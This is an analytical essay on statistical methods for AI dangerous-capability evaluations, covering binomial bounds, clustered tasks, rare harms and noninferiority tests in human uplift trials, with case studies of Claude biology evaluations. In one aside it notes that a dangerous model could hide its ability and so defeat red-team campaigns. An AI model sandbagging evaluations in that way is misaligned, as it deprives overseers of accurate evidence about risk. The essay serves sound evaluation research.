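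The normal-curve bound is least reliable when a model has few or no successes, which is when safety testers need it most. If the model never succeeds, the standard error and the upper bound are both zero, whatever the number of trials. A tester who took this literally could clear a model after one failed attempt, and a model at the 10% limit would pass such a test 90% of the time. With one success in 30 trials, the normal-curve bound is 8.7%, which is under the 10% limit, but the exact bound is 14.9%. A model at the limit gets one success or none in 18% of 30-trial tests, so the tester would falsely clear it more than three times as often as the intended 5%.

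The error shrinks slowly as tests get larger. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend using either the Wilson interval, which is a corrected form of the normal approximation, or a Bayesian interval that initially treats all success rates as equally likely. They consider the exact interval wider than necessary.

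That advice is reasonable for describing a model's performance, but it suits a safety limit less well. The simulations average over true success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%, while the risk of a false clearance depends on how the method performs when the true rate is at the limit. With a limit of 10% and no successes, the one-sided Wilson bound clears a model after 25 tasks, but a model with a true rate of 10% would pass that test 7.2% of the time. The Bayesian bound needs 28 tasks and has a false clearance rate of 5.2%. The exact test needs 29 and keeps the rate below the intended 5%, which seems worth the extra tasks.

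### Seventeen questions out of thirty-three

In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on 33 questions about biological weapons, written by Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience. Experts with relevant PhDs had answered them in summer 2024. Anthropic would consider the threshold reached if the model matched or beat the experts on more than 80% of the questions, or at least 27. Opus 4 beat them on 17. Anthropic called this "well below the threshold of concern".

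The exact test gives the same result, if one treats the questions as a random sample. A model with a true rate of 80% would score 17 or lower about once in 4,400 tests, and the upper bound on the rate is 67%. But Anthropic's mark of 27 is a poor cutoff, because a model at exactly 80% would score below it in half of all tests. Ruling out 80% at the 5% level requires a score of 21 or lower, so a score from 22 to 26 would be below the mark without showing that the model's rate is below the limit. Opus 4's score of 17 is low enough to meet both cutoffs.

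The calculation does not account for grading errors or ties. Anthropic says the evaluation has "low scoring reliability" because people marked the answers by hand. If graders had wrongly denied the model credit on five questions, the corrected score would be 22, and the exact test would narrowly fail to show that the model is below the threshold (the p-value would be 5.1%). Ties matter because the threshold counts questions on which the model matches the experts, while the reported score counts only those it answered better. Any ties would therefore push the comparable score above 17.

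It is harder to say what the 33 questions are a sample of. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. If Anthropic's threshold concerns only these 33 questions, the bound of 67% is probably too wide, because the only uncertainty comes from grading and from the model giving different answers on different runs. If the threshold concerns all the questions that Deloitte's staff might equally well have written, the bound is about right, provided the 33 are typical of them.

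Neither reading supports the claim that the policy needs, which is about help with an actual weapon. The questions are not a random sample of the problems a weapons maker would face, and nobody has a list of those problems to sample from. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) similarly argues that a 60% score on a standard set of cybersecurity questions predicts performance on other questions from that set, but that real tasks do not come from it. As with other proxy tasks, the confidence bound applies only to questions like these.

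### Repeated attempts are not independent trials

Dangerous tasks take a lot of work to write, so testers often run the same few many times. This is fine when the claim is about one task, as with the 32-step network attack, but it makes the binomial test invalid when the claim is about a class of tasks.

A model that always solves one task in ten and never solves the other nine has a true success rate of 10%. If it attempts 29 different tasks drawn at random, it has a 4.7% chance of failing them all, as the test assumes. If it instead attempts one randomly chosen task 29 times, it has a 90% chance of failing every time, the same as if it had attempted the task once.

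Real tests lie somewhere between these extremes. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of attempts per task, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks. ρ is 0 if every task is equally hard for the model and 1 for the all-or-nothing model above. Dividing the total number of attempts by the design effect gives a rough effective sample size.

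Suppose a model gets five attempts at each of six tasks and fails all 30. If the attempts were independent, this would show at the 5% level that its success rate is below a 10% limit, since a model with a 10% success rate would fail all 30 only 4.2% of the time (0.9<sup>30</sup>). But if ρ is one third, the design effect is 1 + 4 × ⅓, or 2.3, and the 30 attempts are equivalent to about 13 independent ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, by Bandana Kaur, warns against putting such a figure into the exact formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials, and recommends modelling the differences between tasks directly. If the success rates of individual tasks follow a beta distribution with an average of 10%, the chance of 30 failures is 16%, about four times the chance for independent attempts. With five attempts per task, the model would have to fail every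 attempt at ten tasks for that chance to fall below 5%.

The same correction applies to any group of questions with something in common. One mathematics test poses each of 250 problems in ten languages. Miller found that allowing for the shared problems made the standard error 1.88 times as large, so the 2,500 questions carried about as much information as 700 independent ones. The factor was 3.05 on a reading test with many questions per passage. Anthropic's "tens of thousands" of harmful test prompts for Opus 4 include versions in several languages, with and without extended reasoning, so the number of independent prompts is presumably much smaller.

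The size of ρ depends on what the questions share. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) reports a ρ of 0.74 for school mathematics problems generated from the same template. The standard deviation of the score between draws was 2.7 percentage points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10. With 10 templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. For programming tasks that shared a code repository, ρ was only about 0.04, and 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as precise an estimate as 26 tasks chosen at random.

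A tester can't reliably estimate ρ from a test built from only a few sources. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a standard minimum of about 50 groups for the usual corrections. When Qiu estimated uncertainty by resampling whole repositories, the 95% intervals covered the true score 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one. Using a ρ estimated from earlier models' results raised coverage to 94% or 95%. A safety tester could do the same for tasks that earlier models sometimes solved. For tasks that no model has solved, earlier results can't provide an estimate, so the tester has to assume a high ρ or write more tasks.

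What to count as one trial is sometimes a matter of judgement. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) checked how often an automated evaluator accepted a false signal. It found no cases among 20 components, which gives an upper bound of 13.9%, below the 20% tolerance set beforehand. Counting each component separately under each test condition gave 0 in 54 and a bound of 5.4%. The paper bases its verdict on the 20 components and reports the 54 only as description.

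Published results often omit the information readers need to make this choice. Kaur cites Claude 2, for which Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The exact 95% interval for that rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of them were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is the rate that matters to users.

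The 33 biology questions cover particular steps towards a weapon, so some clustering is likely, but the verdict holds even with a good deal of it. A model with a true rate of 80% gets half or fewer right 3.3% of the time on ten independent questions, and 5.6% of the time on eight. A score of about half therefore still rules out 80% if the 33 questions carry as much information as at least ten independent ones, which means a design effect of up to about 3.

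### Rare events

For the worst harms, even a success rate of one in a thousand may be too high, and testers usually see no successes. They can always calculate an upper bound on the rate, but it may be far above any useful limit. For example, if 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench suite, produce no successes, the upper bound is 0.57%, or one in 174. The test can't show that the rate is above the limit either, because the lower bound stays at zero when there are no successes, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

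Kaur measures what a clean run is worth by comparing two hypotheses: that the model produces harmful output at an elevated rate *p*, and that it does so at an acceptable rate, taken as half of *p*. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean run under the first divided by its probability under the second:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p*/2)]<sup>*n*</sup>

Multiplying the odds that the model is dangerous by this ratio gives the new odds. With 520 prompts and an elevated rate of 1%, the ratio is 0.07, and someone who began with even odds should end with about a 7% probability that the model is dangerous. With an elevated rate of 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77 and the same person should end at 44%, so the clean run provides almost no evidence about a harm this rare.

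The prompts needed grow in proportion as the rate falls:

| What a clean run must achieve | *p* = 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model at *p* passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds of danger fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds of danger fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The top row is the exact test again. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) gives the same figure, 2,995, for false alarms by software that flags AI-written text. The other rows are for a different question, and which one to use depends on prior beliefs and how harmful each kind of mistake would be. If releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as harmful as delaying a safe one, release is justified once the odds of danger are below 1 in 100. Starting from even odds, reaching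 that point takes 915 prompts at a rate of 1%. A developer who starts out thinking the model is probably safe, at odds of 9 to 1, needs only about 480. Someone other than the developer should probably set the starting odds.

Kaur then turns the formula round. If testers can run at most *N* independent prompts, and a clean run has to multiply the odds by no more than τ, the lowest rate at which a benchmark can do the job is

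*p*<sub>min</sub> ≈ −ln τ ÷ (*N* × ½)

With 100,000 prompts and the modest aim of halving the odds, the boundary is a rate of about 1.4 in 100,000. Below that rate, no benchmark within the budget can provide enough evidence to halve the odds, however varied its prompts. Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that one result can shift belief under a given budget, and concludes that for harms below the boundary, developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

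The boundary depends on an assumed ceiling of 100,000 prompts. Ten million automated prompts, if they were independent, would lower it a hundredfold. Kaur does not claim that any particular weapons category lies below the boundary, since nobody knows the rates. The choice of half as the acceptable rate matters little, because comparing *p* with a rate of zero only halves the boundary.

All these figures also describe an average over the test prompts, but an attacker doesn't choose prompts at random. A rate of one harmful reply in 100,000 may be tolerable with ordinary users but useless as protection against someone who can find the prompt that produces it. Such failures can also be hard for a tester to find. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) prove in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* that, for some broad classes of tasks and models, a test that uses only the model's outputs needs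 at least on the order of *N*/*M* queries to reliably tell a perfect model from one that fails on *M* of *N* tasks, even if the tester chooses each query based on earlier outputs. The number of random prompts required by the rule of three also grows in proportion to *N*/*M*. However, the proof allows a model's errors to fall on any of the tasks. In real models, related prompts tend to succeed or fail together, as Qiu's templates did, and a skilled tester can exploit that.

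Kaur shows how much this could help. Let *q*<sub>1</sub> be the chance that a testing procedure elicits the harm if the model is dangerous, and *q*<sub>0</sub> the chance that it does so if the model is acceptable. The likelihood ratio of *n* clean results is then [(1 − *q*<sub>1</sub>) ÷ (1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>)]<sup>*n*</sup>. An expert campaign with *q*<sub>1</sub> = 90% and *q*<sub>0</sub> = 10% cuts the odds of danger ninefold if it finds no harm. A benchmark aimed at a 0.1% rate needs about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to do the same. But a campaign that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones cuts the odds only by a third. Red teams like to report high attack success rates, but a high rate indicates a good test only if the attacks usually fail against acceptable models.

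The unit of trial here is the whole campaign. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each shaped by the reply to the last, has run one trial, and repeating it means starting again with a different expert and no shared notes. (A dangerous model that hides its ability would lower *q*<sub>1</sub>, a problem for later.)

The 90% and 10% are invented, and measuring the real rates would take a lot of testing. To measure *q*<sub>1</sub>, testers have to run the campaign repeatedly against a positive control, a model known to have the capability. By the exact test, showing that *q*<sub>1</sub> is above 90% takes 29 successful campaigns in a row. Five out of five would show only that it is above 55%. With that bound, and *q*<sub>0</sub> still at 10%, testers could count on an empty campaign to halve the odds of danger, as about 1,400 clean prompts would.

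## Noninferiority and equivalence tests in trials of human uplift

The tests so far concern what a model can do on its own. Many thresholds depend instead on uplift, and measuring uplift requires a trial with two groups of people. One group uses the model, and the other uses only the baseline resources the policy specifies, such as the internet. The ratio between the groups' results contains chance error from both.

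To clear a model, a developer has to show that the help it gives people in doing something dangerous is below a set margin, which calls for a noninferiority test. Medical researchers use these tests to rule out that a new treatment is "unacceptably worse" than the standard one (Fleming, 2007). In an uplift trial, "worse" means that the model gives people more help with the dangerous task.

### Ruling out a large uplift

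A noninferiority test has four steps:

1. Before the trial, fix the margin, the largest uplift that counts as acceptable. Suppose it is 2×.
2. Set the null hypothesis at the margin: people with the model succeed at least twice as often as people without it.
3. Run the trial and compute the upper confidence bound on the uplift.
4. If the bound is below 2×, reject the null and clear the model. If not, the model stays uncleared.

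Suppose that 20 of 200 people succeed without the model and 24 of 200 succeed with it, an observed uplift of 1.2×. The logarithm of such a ratio is roughly normally distributed, with standard error

SE = √(1/*a* − 1/*n*<sub>a</sub> + 1/*b* − 1/*n*<sub>b</sub>)

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of successes in the two groups, and *n*<sub>a</sub> and *n*<sub>b</sub> are the group sizes. Here the standard error is 0.286. At the 5% significance level the upper bound is 1.2 × *e*<sup>1.645 × 0.286</sup>, or 1.92×, so the trial rules out an uplift of 2×. With 5 and 6 successes in groups of 50, the observed uplift would again be 1.2×, but the bound would be 3.1×, too high to clear the model.

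Drug regulators are usually stricter. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), compares the margin with the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, which allows an error rate of only 2.5%. By that standard, the bound in the larger trial is 2.10×, and the model fails.

### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test with a margin of 2× checks that the true ratio lies between ½ and 2. The usual procedure, which the statistician Schuirmann described in 1981, splits the null hypothesis into two parts and tests each at the 5% level:

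- upper null: the ratio is 2 or more (reject it if the upper 95% bound is below 2)
- lower null: the ratio is ½ or less (reject it if the lower 95% bound is above ½)

The tester claims equivalence only after rejecting both.

Using two tests at 5% each keeps the rate of false equivalence claims to at most 5%, not 10%, because the true ratio can't be above 2 and below ½ at once. If the ratio is 2 or more, a false claim requires wrongly rejecting the upper null, which happens at most 5% of the time. Having to reject the lower null as well can only make a false claim rarer. The same reasoning applies if the ratio is ½ or less.

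This is also why the procedure uses a 90% interval, which leaves out 5% at the top and 5% at the bottom. Instead of running the two tests, a tester can check whether this interval lies inside the margins. In the larger invented trial, it runs from 0.75 to 1.92, which is inside. In its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), the European Medicines Agency asks for a 95% interval, which allows an error rate of 2.5%.

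A safety decision usually needs only the upper side of an equivalence test, which checks that uplift is below the margin. The FDA likewise treats noninferiority trials of drugs as one-sided, because a better new drug is not a problem. A model that made people much worse at building weapons would fail an equivalence test, even though that result is no cause for alarm. The lower side is still worth checking, since a large apparent drop in success may mean that something went wrong in the trial.

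### What could justify a margin

In the usual noninferiority drug trial, a company tries to show that its new drug works by comparing it with an older one, because giving patients a placebo would be unethical. FDA starts from M1, the whole effect of the older drug compared with a placebo, estimated from past trials. If the new drug could be worse than the old one by M1, it might do nothing, so M1 is the largest margin a company can use. Usually the company has to use a smaller margin, M2, which depends on how much of the older drug's benefit doctors think it important to keep. Suppose past trials show, on a cautious reading, that an antibiotic cures 20 more patients in 100 than a placebo does. M1 is then 20 percentage points, and if doctors want to keep at least half the benefit, M2 is 10.

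M2 is a judgement, unlike M1, which comes from data. Drug companies complained that the draft guidance defined M2 "vaguely" and "subjectively", and the trade-press report *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, from Citeline, notes that the agency offered no new definition in the final version. The guidance also leaves out trials of drug safety. EMA's draft includes them, describing them as trials that compare a treatment with another drug, a placebo or no treatment to show that it doesn't raise the risk of a side effect by an unacceptable amount. An uplift trial has this form, with the internet-only group replacing the no-treatment group.

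An uplift margin could have an anchor like M1. Researchers can measure the barrier that lack of expertise poses to novices by comparing them with experts when neither group has the model. If experts succeed nine times as often, an uplift of 9× would remove the barrier. Policymakers who wanted to keep half of it on a logarithmic scale would set the margin at the square root of 9, or 3×. Choosing the fraction is still a judgement, but everyone can see the barrier it applies to.

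A margin can also come from tolerable harm. In the earlier example of network intrusions, the regulator's budget for added harm let the success rate rise from 2% to 3%, a margin of 1.5×. Developers could also base the margin on the help that people already get from other tools. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe how developers without a direct measure of safety argue that a system is "no worse than baseline". They warn that often nobody has certified the baseline as safe, so existing help is the weakest basis for a margin unless someone has judged that help acceptable.

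Even a well-chosen margin is useless if the trial lacks what regulators call assay sensitivity, the ability to detect a larger effect if there is one. Poor methods tend to make two groups look alike. The EMA points out that this raises the chance of falsely finding noninferiority, but not of falsely finding that a drug is better. In an uplift trial, this could happen if people don't know how to get useful answers from the model, or if members of the control group secretly use AI. The most direct check in medicine is a third group that receives a placebo, so that researchers can confirm that the older drug worked in this trial too. An uplift trial could add a group coached by a human expert. If even the coached group did no better than the control group, a low uplift from the model would be weak evidence that the model provides little help.

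### Reporting the smallest margin the data support

Koobs and Koning (2026) argue in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* that researchers should report the smallest margin that the data support instead of defending a single margin. For a 5% error rate, this is the upper 95% confidence bound, which is 1.92× in the larger invented trial. Whatever the true uplift is, a bound computed this way is below it at most 5% of the time. Westlake effectively proposed this approach in the 1970s, before other statisticians and then regulators settled on fixed margins.

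The main gain is that readers with different limits can use the same figure. The figure also helps someone choosing among more than two options. Suppose a regulator must choose among several levels of safeguards, and harm never falls as uplift rises. The regulator can calculate the harm under each level as if uplift were 1.92×. The true expected harm of the chosen level will exceed the calculated harm at most 5% of the time, even if the regulator chose after seeing the data. A verdict of "below 2×" gives a guarantee only about 2×. Koobs and Koning show that such a verdict is all a decision maker needs if harm depends only on whether the true uplift is above or below the margin. They suspect that this is rare, because if it were common, researchers would find margins easier to choose.

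Harm probably rises fairly gradually with uplift, but a safety policy's requirements change at a single threshold, so someone still has to decide whether the model is above it.

The approach loses the protection against moving the limit after seeing the results. Campbell and Gustafson object that every data set passes at its own smallest margin by construction. Ng adds that an identical second trial would have only an even chance of passing at that margin. Koobs and Koning answer that the figure is meant to inform decisions, so its performance as a pass mark is irrelevant. This is a fair defence of the statistics, but a developer who sees a bound of 3.7× can still claim that 3.7× was acceptable all along. The simplest remedy is to fix the limit beforehand and publish the bound as well, so that anyone can compare the two.

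The error rate also has to stay fixed. A developer who computes bounds at 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% and reports the most convenient one loses the guarantee on the error rate. Koobs and Koning use e-values to allow this choice. An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, so large values are rare under the null. A value of 20 counts as a rejection at the 5% level (1 in 20), and a form of the guarantee holds on average even when the level depends on the data. However, the resulting bound is higher. With a common form of e-value and a normally distributed estimate, the 5% bound lies at least 2.45 standard errors above the estimate instead of 1.645. In the larger invented trial, this raises the bound from 1.92× to 2.4×, so the model would no longer pass at 2×.

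### A planning trial with nine people per group

In 2025 Anthropic tested how much Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan. The control group used the internet, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric. (The figure of 1.82× for Opus 4 that Anterola and colleagues report comes from a different trial, with experts.)

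Anthropic judged from its threat analysis that an uplift of 5× or more would add significant risk, while 2.8× or less would keep risk acceptable. It considers written plans a much weaker test than real work, but used similar limits for this trial to be cautious.

Opus 4's uplift was 2.53×, which is under 2.8×. Judging whether it is far enough under requires a confidence interval for the ratio of two average scores. Fieller's method finds this interval by testing each possible ratio *r*. If the true ratio is *r*, the average score with the model minus *r* times the control average should differ from zero only by chance. The interval contains every *r* that this test doesn't reject.

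The average scores were 63% ± 13% with Opus 4 and 25% ± 13% without it. Suppose each group had nine people and ± means one standard deviation. For a ratio of 2.8, the difference is 63 − 2.8 × 25, or −7 points, with a standard error of (13 ÷ √9) × √(1 + 2.8²), or 12.9 points. That is only about half a standard error below zero (the p-value is about 30%), so the trial can't rule out a ratio of 2.8. For a ratio of 5, the difference is −62 points with a standard error of 22 points. The p-value is 0.6%, so the trial rules out a ratio of 5.

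Anthropic doesn't define the ±, however, and the intervals depend heavily on what it means:

| 90% interval if ± is | Opus 4 (2.53×) | Sonnet 4 (1.70×) |
|---|---|---|
| one standard deviation | 1.9× to 3.7× | 1.2× to 2.5× |
| half the width of a 95% interval | 1.7× to 4.2× | 1.1× to 2.85× |
| one standard error | 1.1× to 27.5× | 0.7× to 18× |

The bottom row is hard to believe. It implies that the control group's individual scores had a standard deviation of 39 points around an average of 25%. On a scale from 0 to 100%, that is possible only if almost everyone scored close to 0 or close to 100%. But every participant in the trial made critical errors, so scores close to 100% are unlikely.

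On any of these readings, the trial can't show that Opus 4's uplift is below 2.8×, even though the point estimate is below that limit. Anthropic reached the same conclusion without publishing an interval, calling the result "sufficiently close" to the limit that it could not rule out the higher risk level.

Anthropic judged that Sonnet 4 was below the limit. The data support this if the undefined ± is a standard deviation, but narrowly fail to if it is half the width of a 95% interval. If it is a standard deviation, the whole interval is above 1, so Sonnet 4 clearly helps people but still passes. The FDA's list of possible results of a noninferiority trial includes the same outcome, in which a drug is measurably worse than its comparator but still meets the standard. Anthropic also ran the trial on an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable, and the interval can't account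 for that difference.

Groups of nine can be large enough if the model's true uplift is well below 2.8×. If the true uplift were 1.5× and scores varied as much as they did in this trial, a trial with nine people per group would rule out 2.8× about 78% of the time. If the true uplift were about 2.5×, reaching 80% would take roughly 190 people per group.

The scoring scale also limits what the trial can show. With a control score of 25%, even perfect plans would give an uplift of only 4×, so Anthropic could hardly have observed 5×. Its alternative upper limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also out of reach if it means a gain of 80 percentage points. Ruling out 5× therefore means less than the p-value suggests. A tester who sets a limit as a ratio should first check that the control group's expected score leaves room to exceed it.

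### A laboratory trial with few successes

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested people in a real laboratory rather than on written plans. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence, using only materials that were safe to handle. Half the participants had only the internet. The rest could also use the best mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

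The main outcome was completing all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus). Of the 77 people with AI, 4 succeeded, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The uplift was 0.79×, with a 95% interval from 0.24× to 2.62×.

Anthropic set its limits of 2.8× and 5× for written plans, and Hong and colleagues designed their trial to detect a benefit, so nobody had fixed either limit as a margin for this laboratory work. Applying the limits afterwards is a useful illustration of the test, but it can't show that the models meet any policy.

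The trial rules out 5× comfortably and 2.8× narrowly, even at the regulators' 2.5% error rate. It doesn't rule out 2×, even at the 5% level, where the same method gives an upper bound of 2.2×. An equivalence test at the 5% level with a margin of 2.8× would fail, because it would also have to rule out ratios below 1 ÷ 2.8, or 0.36, and the data can't exclude a ratio as low as 0.28. Such a low ratio would mean that AI made the participants perform much worse, which is irrelevant to safety.

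At the stricter error rate, either one more success in the AI group or a different interval method would change the verdict on 2.8×. Hong and colleagues used Koopman's score method, which suits small counts, and the upper end of their 95% interval was 2.62×. One more success in the AI group would raise that figure to about 3.1×. With the original counts, the logarithm formula from the invented trial would give 2.83×, just over the limit. A protocol for a noninferiority trial therefore has to name the interval method as well as the margin.

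Whether the margin is set in percentage points or as a ratio matters even more. The AI group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower, with a 95% interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher. A tester with a margin of 10 points would have cleared the models easily, although going from 6.6% to 16% would more than double the number of people who succeed. When a task is too hard for nearly everyone, any difference between the groups is small, so the trial passes for the reason that EMA warns about. A ratio is safer when successes are rare, because having few of them widens the interval and makes the model harder to clear.

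The single tasks show the opposite problem, which is a control group that does too well:

| Task | Success without AI | Uplift (95% interval) | Largest uplift possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 1.05× (0.89–1.25) | 1.3× |
| Cell culture | 55% | 1.25× (0.97–1.62) | 1.8× |
| DNA assembly | 18% | 0.85× (0.42–1.69) | 5.4× |
| Virus production | 12% | 1.54× (0.72–3.29) | 8.4× |
| RNA measurement | 6.6% | 1.58× (0.57–4.43) | 15× |

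An uplift of 2.8× was impossible for pipetting and cell culture, so ruling it out is uninformative. The result for DNA assembly is informative, but the trial is too small to rule out a 2.8× uplift for the last two tasks.

Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which treats the tasks as related and allows for differences in participants' skill. For a "typical" task of this kind, it gives an uplift of 1.42×, with a 95% interval from 0.74× to 2.62×. (The upper end matches the one for the main outcome by coincidence.) They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. The estimate is also for a single task, while an attacker has to complete a sequence. If three independent tasks each had an uplift of 1.42×, the uplift for completing all three would be 1.42³, or 2.9×. The model's direct estimate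 for the three core tasks is lower, at 1.32× (0.69× to 2.35×). Policy writers have to specify which of these quantities their limit applies to.

Some results suggest that the AI helped somewhat. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and it finished the cell culture task about six days sooner. The participants may also have got less out of the models than a determined attacker would. They had four hours of training in AI use, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

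### A large uplift on digital tasks

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) got a very different result with models of about the same generation. The 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The paper reports that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87.

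That figure is an odds ratio, and Anthropic's limits are ratios of scores. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. To convert an odds ratio (OR) to an uplift, one needs the control group's success rate *p*<sub>0</sub>:

uplift = OR ÷ (1 − *p*<sub>0</sub> + *p*<sub>0</sub> × OR)

An odds ratio of 4.16 is an uplift of 3.6× if the control rate is 5%, but 1.6× if it is 50%. Zhang and colleagues estimate adjusted accuracy at about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, so the uplift is roughly 3.4×. At a control rate of 5%, their interval converts to about 2.4× to 5.3×.

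Both of Anthropic's limits fall inside that range, so at the 2.5% error rate the study doesn't show whether the uplift is above or below either one, even though it gives very strong evidence that AI helps. A 90% interval would end at about 4.9×, just under the upper limit. But if the control rate were 4% instead of 5%, it would end at 5.1×.

The average also combines tasks with very different results. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about solving problems in virus experiments, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without, a ratio of 5.4. On a long virology design task, they did slightly worse with AI, scoring 53.4% against 58.2%. Both groups had received the key scientific paper for that task, which removed much of the difficulty for the control group. Ten people answered all the written and multiple-choice questions, so the results depend on a small sample of novices.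 But the models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so people more skilled at using them would probably have gained more.

Zhang and colleagues also tested experts without AI on some of the question sets, which allows a rough check on the limits. The experts scored 22.2% on the virology test, 4.4 times the unaided novices' score, and 3.0 times the novices' score on a test about handling human pathogens. An uplift of 5× would put novices above the experts on both tests, and 2.8× would close most of the gap on the second. A margin of 5× is therefore too lenient for these tasks if it is meant to preserve some of the barrier that expertise creates.

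Novices with AI answered questions several times as accurately as novices without it, but in the laboratory trial, novices with AI completed the core tasks no more often than those without it. This difference is a reason not to use a margin set for one kind of task for another.

### What it costs to rule out an uplift

Hong and colleagues planned their trial on the assumption that 18.8% of people would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and skilled forecasters whom they surveyed expected 12% and 27%. The actual rates were about 6%, and low rates make an uplift expensive to rule out. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

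*n* ≈ (*z*<sub>α</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>)² × [(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)/*p*<sub>0</sub> + (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)/*p*<sub>1</sub>] ÷ (ln *M* − ln *R*)²

Here *p*<sub>0</sub> and *p*<sub>1</sub> are the success rates without and with the model, *R* is the true uplift and *M* is the margin. As in the formula for the gray region, the leading factor is about 6.2 for a 5% significance level and 80% power. The table gives approximate group sizes:

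| Success without AI | True uplift | To rule out 5× | 2.8× | 2× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | none | 70 | 165 | 365 |
| 6.6% | 1.42× | 95 | 320 | 1,255 |
| 18.8% | none | 20 | 50 | 110 |
| 18.8% | 1.42× | 30 | 95 | 370 |

With 76 or 77 people per group and a success rate of 6.6%, a model that gave no help would have only about an even chance of passing at 2.8×, so Hong and colleagues' trial was somewhat lucky to pass. If the success rate had been 18.8%, as planned, the same number of people would have been more than enough for a model with no effect.

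A trial with 165 people per group and the same schedule would take more than 50,000 hours of laboratory time. Ruling out a 2× uplift would take about 114,000 hours, even if the model gave no uplift. If the true uplift were 1.42×, the pooled estimate, ruling out 2× would take about 2,500 people.

Developers can make such a trial cheaper by choosing tasks on which about one novice in five succeeds unaided. Successes are then common enough to estimate the ratio precisely, and there is still room for an uplift of up to 5×. Hong and colleagues thought they had chosen such tasks, and they suggest larger pilot studies to estimate the success rate beforehand. But almost every novice fails at the steps that stop most would-be attackers, so a developer who chooses easier tasks may get a precise estimate of help that makes little difference to the danger.

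## Comparing a new model with one already judged acceptable

A developer can avoid a 50,000-hour laboratory trial by arguing that its new model should be acceptable because it is no more capable than an older one the developer has already assessed and found acceptable. This is a noninferiority claim with the older model as the comparator, so it needs a margin and an upper confidence bound, as an uplift trial does.

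### Two claims from Anthropic

Anthropic used this argument for Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026. Claude Mythos 5, its most capable model, had scored higher than Sonnet 5 on every automated test of AI research, so Anthropic wrote that its analysis of Mythos 5 "bounds the case" for Sonnet 5. For novel biological weapons, it judged Sonnet 5 "broadly comparable" to Claude Opus 4.8 and repeated its conclusion about that model.

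In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 was "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, its strongest model on general release, and was weaker than Mythos 5 on novel weapons. Because it judged that Opus 5 did not go beyond Mythos 5, Anthropic ran only automated biology tests. It skipped uplift trials and expert red-teaming, the studies most likely to contradict that judgment.

Developers who can make such claims also have less to do under the EU's voluntary code of practice. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most advanced models and, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, developers need not repeat parts of earlier risk assessments that are "still appropriate". *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), from the same institute, notes that a model "already proven comparably safe" does not need independent outside evaluators. *The EU Code of Practice*,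 a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. Once the company has shown that Opus is safe, it has little left to do for the two smaller models if it gives them similar safeguards.

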